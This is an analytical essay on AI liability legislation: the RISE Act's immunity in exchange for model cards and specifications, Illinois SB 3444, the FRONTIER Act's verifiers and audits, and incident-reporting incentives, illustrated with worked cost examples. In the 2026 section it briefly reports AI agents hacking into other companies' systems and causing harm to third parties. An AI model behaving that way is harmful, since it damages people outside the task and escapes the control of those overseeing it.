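The *RISE Act of 2025*, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from many damages claims if they publish documents about their product. It does not require a certifier's approval, unlike the first version of SB 813, which would have protected developers and deployers once a certifier had approved their model. The immunity would cover errors the product makes while a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses it for a client. An injured client would have to pursue the professional rather than the vendor, the reverse of HUD's 2019 proposal.

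VentureBeat (2025) called the RISE Act the first stand-alone bill to combine a liability shield for AI developers with a transparency mandate. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) shows the bill still in the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

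### What developers would have to publish

The bill defines a developer as anyone who creates, trains or modifies an AI product, controls its design, or sells it under their own brand. It sets no minimum size, so a start-up selling software to tax advisers could qualify as easily as OpenAI. A hospital that retrains a vendor's model on its own patients' data might qualify too.

The RISE Act defines an "error" as either a failure to do something the product is presented as able to do, or a false, misleading or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Negligence claims also depend on foreseeable harm, so the immunity would bar many of the claims an injured client could otherwise bring.

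The professional must be a licensed individual who owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment. The bill would not cover a chatbot that advises patients directly. It probably would not cover the mortgage lender's credit score either, because an applicant does not hire the lender for advice.

The developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both current. The model card describes the product's training data, tests, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including any guiding document used in training and the hidden "system prompt" the product receives before a user types anything. The developer can redact trade secrets unrelated to safety, but must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation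 of the product's known limitations and failure modes.

The bill does not require the product to perform well, and nobody checks the documents in advance. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a thin card is enough if every developer publishes one. If one developer publishes detailed results for each type of patient, its competitors may have to follow, although the bill does not specify whether they must match the best card or a typical one.

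A developer would lose the immunity through reckless or willful misconduct. Claims of fraud and knowing misrepresentation could also proceed, but the bill would preempt other state claims that the immunity covers. This preemption is narrower than that of a budget provision Congress was considering at the same time. PYMNTS explained that the provision would have barred states from restricting AI's design, performance and documentation and from setting liability rules for it.

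A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new failure. If a flaw injures two patients a day, 60 could be hurt before the deadline, and the developer might stay immune unless its silence was reckless. If a developer releases a new version every 30 days, its documents could also always be one version behind. A court could avoid this result by treating each major version as a new product, whose documents must be ready before release.

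### A doctor relies on a tool that errs

Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool to recommend doses of a blood thinner. Of every 1,000 patients, 20 have severe kidney disease. The tool gets the dose wrong for four of these 20 and for 16 of the other 980, so it is 98% accurate overall. Checking a dose by hand costs $20 of the doctor's time, and an error she misses does $900 of harm on average.

If the model card gives only overall accuracy, checking a patient prevents an average of $18 of harm, less than the $20 the check costs. If the card reports results for kidney patients separately, the doctor can see that checking one of them prevents $180 of harm. She would then spend $400 to check all 20 and prevent $3,600 of harm. Good disclosure can therefore make a professional's vigilance much more effective.

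Suppose the tool gives a kidney patient too high a dose and she suffers serious bleeding. Without the Act, she can sue the doctor for malpractice and the developer for negligence, and perhaps also for a product defect if the court treats software as a product. Under the Act, the outcome depends on what the developer knew and published.

| What happened | Who is likely to owe damages now | Who would owe them under the Act |
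|---|---|---|
| The documents warned about kidney patients, and the doctor ignored the warning | The doctor, perhaps with the developer | The doctor |
| The developer never tested the tool on kidney patients, though a careful one would have | The developer | Probably nobody, unless its peers' model cards cover such tests |
| The developer knew about the weakness for months and kept quiet | The developer | The developer, if a warning would have prevented the injury |

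The second row is the most worrying because immunity can discourage testing. The developer must disclose the limitations it knows about, and it learns of them by testing. If it skips a test, it has no new weakness to disclose and faces no liability for the omission unless a court finds it reckless. Without immunity, the developer would have a reason to run the test, because an injured patient could argue that it should have.

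The rule in the third row has a loophole. A developer that misses the 30-day deadline loses its immunity only if the missing update caused the harm. If one doctor in ten reads updates, most patients would struggle to show that a warning would have changed their treatment, so a developer whose documents few doctors read risks little by letting them go out of date. The bill separately requires developers to maintain the documents continuously, which might give a court another reason to deny immunity.

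The doctor would want to know whether the tool works on patients like hers, where it fails and which version she is using. The model card could include all of this, but the bill does not require results for each type of patient. The specification would be more useful for finding odd instructions, such as one to keep answers short, which might lead the tool to leave out warnings. Neither document replaces a local test, as Michigan's results for Epic's sepsis model showed.

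### The case for shielding the developer

The bill's findings give as the main reasons for immunity that uncertainty about who pays for AI errors discourages professionals from using helpful tools, and that developers reveal too little for professionals to judge what the tools can do. Lummis's office, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), stresses that professionals would keep their legal duty to verify a system's outputs and stand behind their advice, and denies that the bill gives AI blanket immunity.

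This division of labor makes some sense because a doctor sees the patient and the law already requires her to use her judgment. De Chiara and colleagues found that making the expert liable works best when buyers can observe a system's accuracy. The bill's approach therefore depends, in effect, on whether published documents would make accuracy visible.

Even if the documents were perfect, the RISE Act's shield could discourage worthwhile safety improvements. Suppose a tool's errors do $10 million of harm a year, and a $3 million improvement would halve it. A developer that paid for all the harm would make the improvement. Under the shield, it would do so only if buyers paid at least $3 million more for the better tool. If doctors and hospitals owe damages for 40% of the harm, the improvement saves them only $2 million in damages, so they won't pay enough for it unless it also saves them at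 least $1 million in checking. Malpractice law covers only careless errors, so professionals may well bear less than half of the harm.

The immunity is also optional, so a developer with an embarrassing specification could keep it secret and accept the risk of lawsuits. It gives developers with few assets little reason to publish anything, because they have less to lose in court.

### What the labs asked for in 2026

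The RISE Act would do little about the harms that dominated the federal debate in 2026, such as AI agents that hack into other companies' systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that AI labs were asking for a liability exemption and should not get one (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He argued that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold the creators liable for what they build. In a later interview, he added that the labs "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

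Days before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that work on preventing risks needs time to catch up with what the models can do. As Bracken notes, the essay also asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked on voluntary standards. This most likely means a waiver from antitrust law, which limits what rival companies can agree on. In March, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) had already described the labs' fear of antitrust liability. An antitrust waiver would not stop someone harmed by a model from suing.

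Bessent's charge much better describes Illinois's SB 3444, a bill that OpenAI had supported in the spring. It would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". According to Fortune (2026), these were harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage, including harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that a model helped to create. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that the bill would not have protected developers from liability for harm they caused intentionally or recklessly.

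The developer also had to meet requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports. According to BillTrack50, it could instead accept the European Union's safety requirements or make a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", so the two labs did not share a position on immunity. In July the governor instead signed SB 315, the audit law that both companies had supported.

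The threshold in SB 3444 would have created a strange incentive. A careless developer could have owed the full amount if its model caused $900 million in property damage, but nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion and the developer met the bill's conditions. An emergency measure that reduced the damage from $1.1 billion to $900 million could therefore have made the developer liable for $900 million.

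Without an exemption for developers, it would still be unclear who is liable. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who must pay when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful its developer had to be. Both the developer and the user influence what an agent does, so each can blame the other.

Several members of Congress want to resolve this in favor of injured people. In October, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). For example, the third party could be a company whose database was hacked by an agent it never used. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents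 liable for hacking, with criminal and civil penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. That would remove the doubt about whether software counts as a product.

### Verification without immunity

In July, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte of California had introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of the June draft on licensed verifiers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and shows that the bill is before two House committees. The bill would require the richest developers to hire an IVO but would give them no immunity in return.

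The duties increase with a company's revenue and AI spending. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would have to retain an IVO continuously. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day.

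The bill would stop states from adding their own obligations on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and would displace laws like Illinois's SB 315. But according to the summary, it would also preserve generally applicable laws, which should include negligence law. A developer might still use *Riegel* to argue that a jury cannot fault it for failing to hire a second auditor, because the federal law has taken over auditing. The clause preserving general laws should usually defeat that argument.

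An IVO would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which differs from whether the developer took reasonable care. Suppose a model brings $100 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm, and a $5 million safeguard would reduce that harm by $1 billion. The model passes the IVO's test without the safeguard, but the developer is negligent under the B < PL test for omitting it. If Congress later made verification a complete defense, developers would lose a legal reason to add such safeguards.

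The draft gives IVOs a reason to be strict. An IVO would lose its license if a model it verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that fears losing its license may report too many weaknesses rather than too few, which is a less serious mistake when the harm could be catastrophic.

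### Losses larger than the developer

To illustrate the case against an exemption, Bessent cited a lab employee's warning of a 10% chance of human extinction. Liability can do least about that harm, because no one would survive to sue. For smaller disasters, its effect depends on how much the developer owns. A developer worth $300 billion could pay for a $50 billion disaster in full, unlike the $1 billion developer in the earlier example. A safeguard that lowered the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points would save the larger developer $50 million a year in expected damages.

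Liability can therefore give the largest labs an incentive to prevent a wide range of disasters. SB 3444 would have removed most of that incentive by ending liability for property damage above $1 billion. The RISE Act would remove the incentive to prevent a different set of harms, errors that injure one client at a time. Even a fairly small developer can usually pay for those, so the threat of damages should be an effective deterrent.

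Direct oversight matters most for companies that could not pay damages, but the FRONTIER Act's thresholds would miss some of them. A new lab that had spent $5 billion on AI and earned nothing would not need a yearly audit or continuous verification, because these requirements apply only to companies that exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. The bill would let regulators raise these thresholds but not lower them. The Commerce Department could still temporarily suspend such a lab's model if it discovered an imminent catastrophic risk in time.

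### Paying for information

*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that, at a White House meeting in November, the administration's AI task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that labs would report serious incidents. The account comes from an unnamed official. A month earlier, the same task force had threatened companies that were slow to report.

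Suppose a lab would pay a $10 million penalty for an incident it reports and $50 million for one it hides, and regulators discover 10% of hidden incidents. Hiding an incident would cost $5 million on average, so the lab would hide it. Regulators can make reporting less expensive than hiding by lowering the penalty for reported incidents below $5 million, as the task force suggested, or by raising the penalty for hidden ones above $100 million. The FRONTIER Act takes the second approach. A lab that hid a critical incident for a year could pay up to $365 million, or $36.5 million on average if regulators found one in ten hidden incidents.

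The task force's offer is a better trade than the RISE Act in one respect, because it concerns action by regulators and would leave injured people free to sue. A requirement to report incidents is also harder to satisfy with vague language than a requirement to list limitations, because an incident report describes something that happened. A model card that warned about 50 groups of patients might satisfy the RISE Act, but if those groups included 900 of a doctor's 1,000 patients, she would learn little from it about whom to check first.

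Congress could also require the model card without granting immunity in exchange. The FRONTIER Act would make all frontier developers publish information about their models' capabilities, intended uses and risks while leaving them open to lawsuits. The act would not cover the many smaller companies that build tools for doctors and lawyers. Lawmakers could offer those companies a rebuttable presumption instead of immunity, but only if they had tested their tools on the main groups of people the tools were meant to serve. The developer in the example would then have to test its tool on kidney patients to get the presumption.
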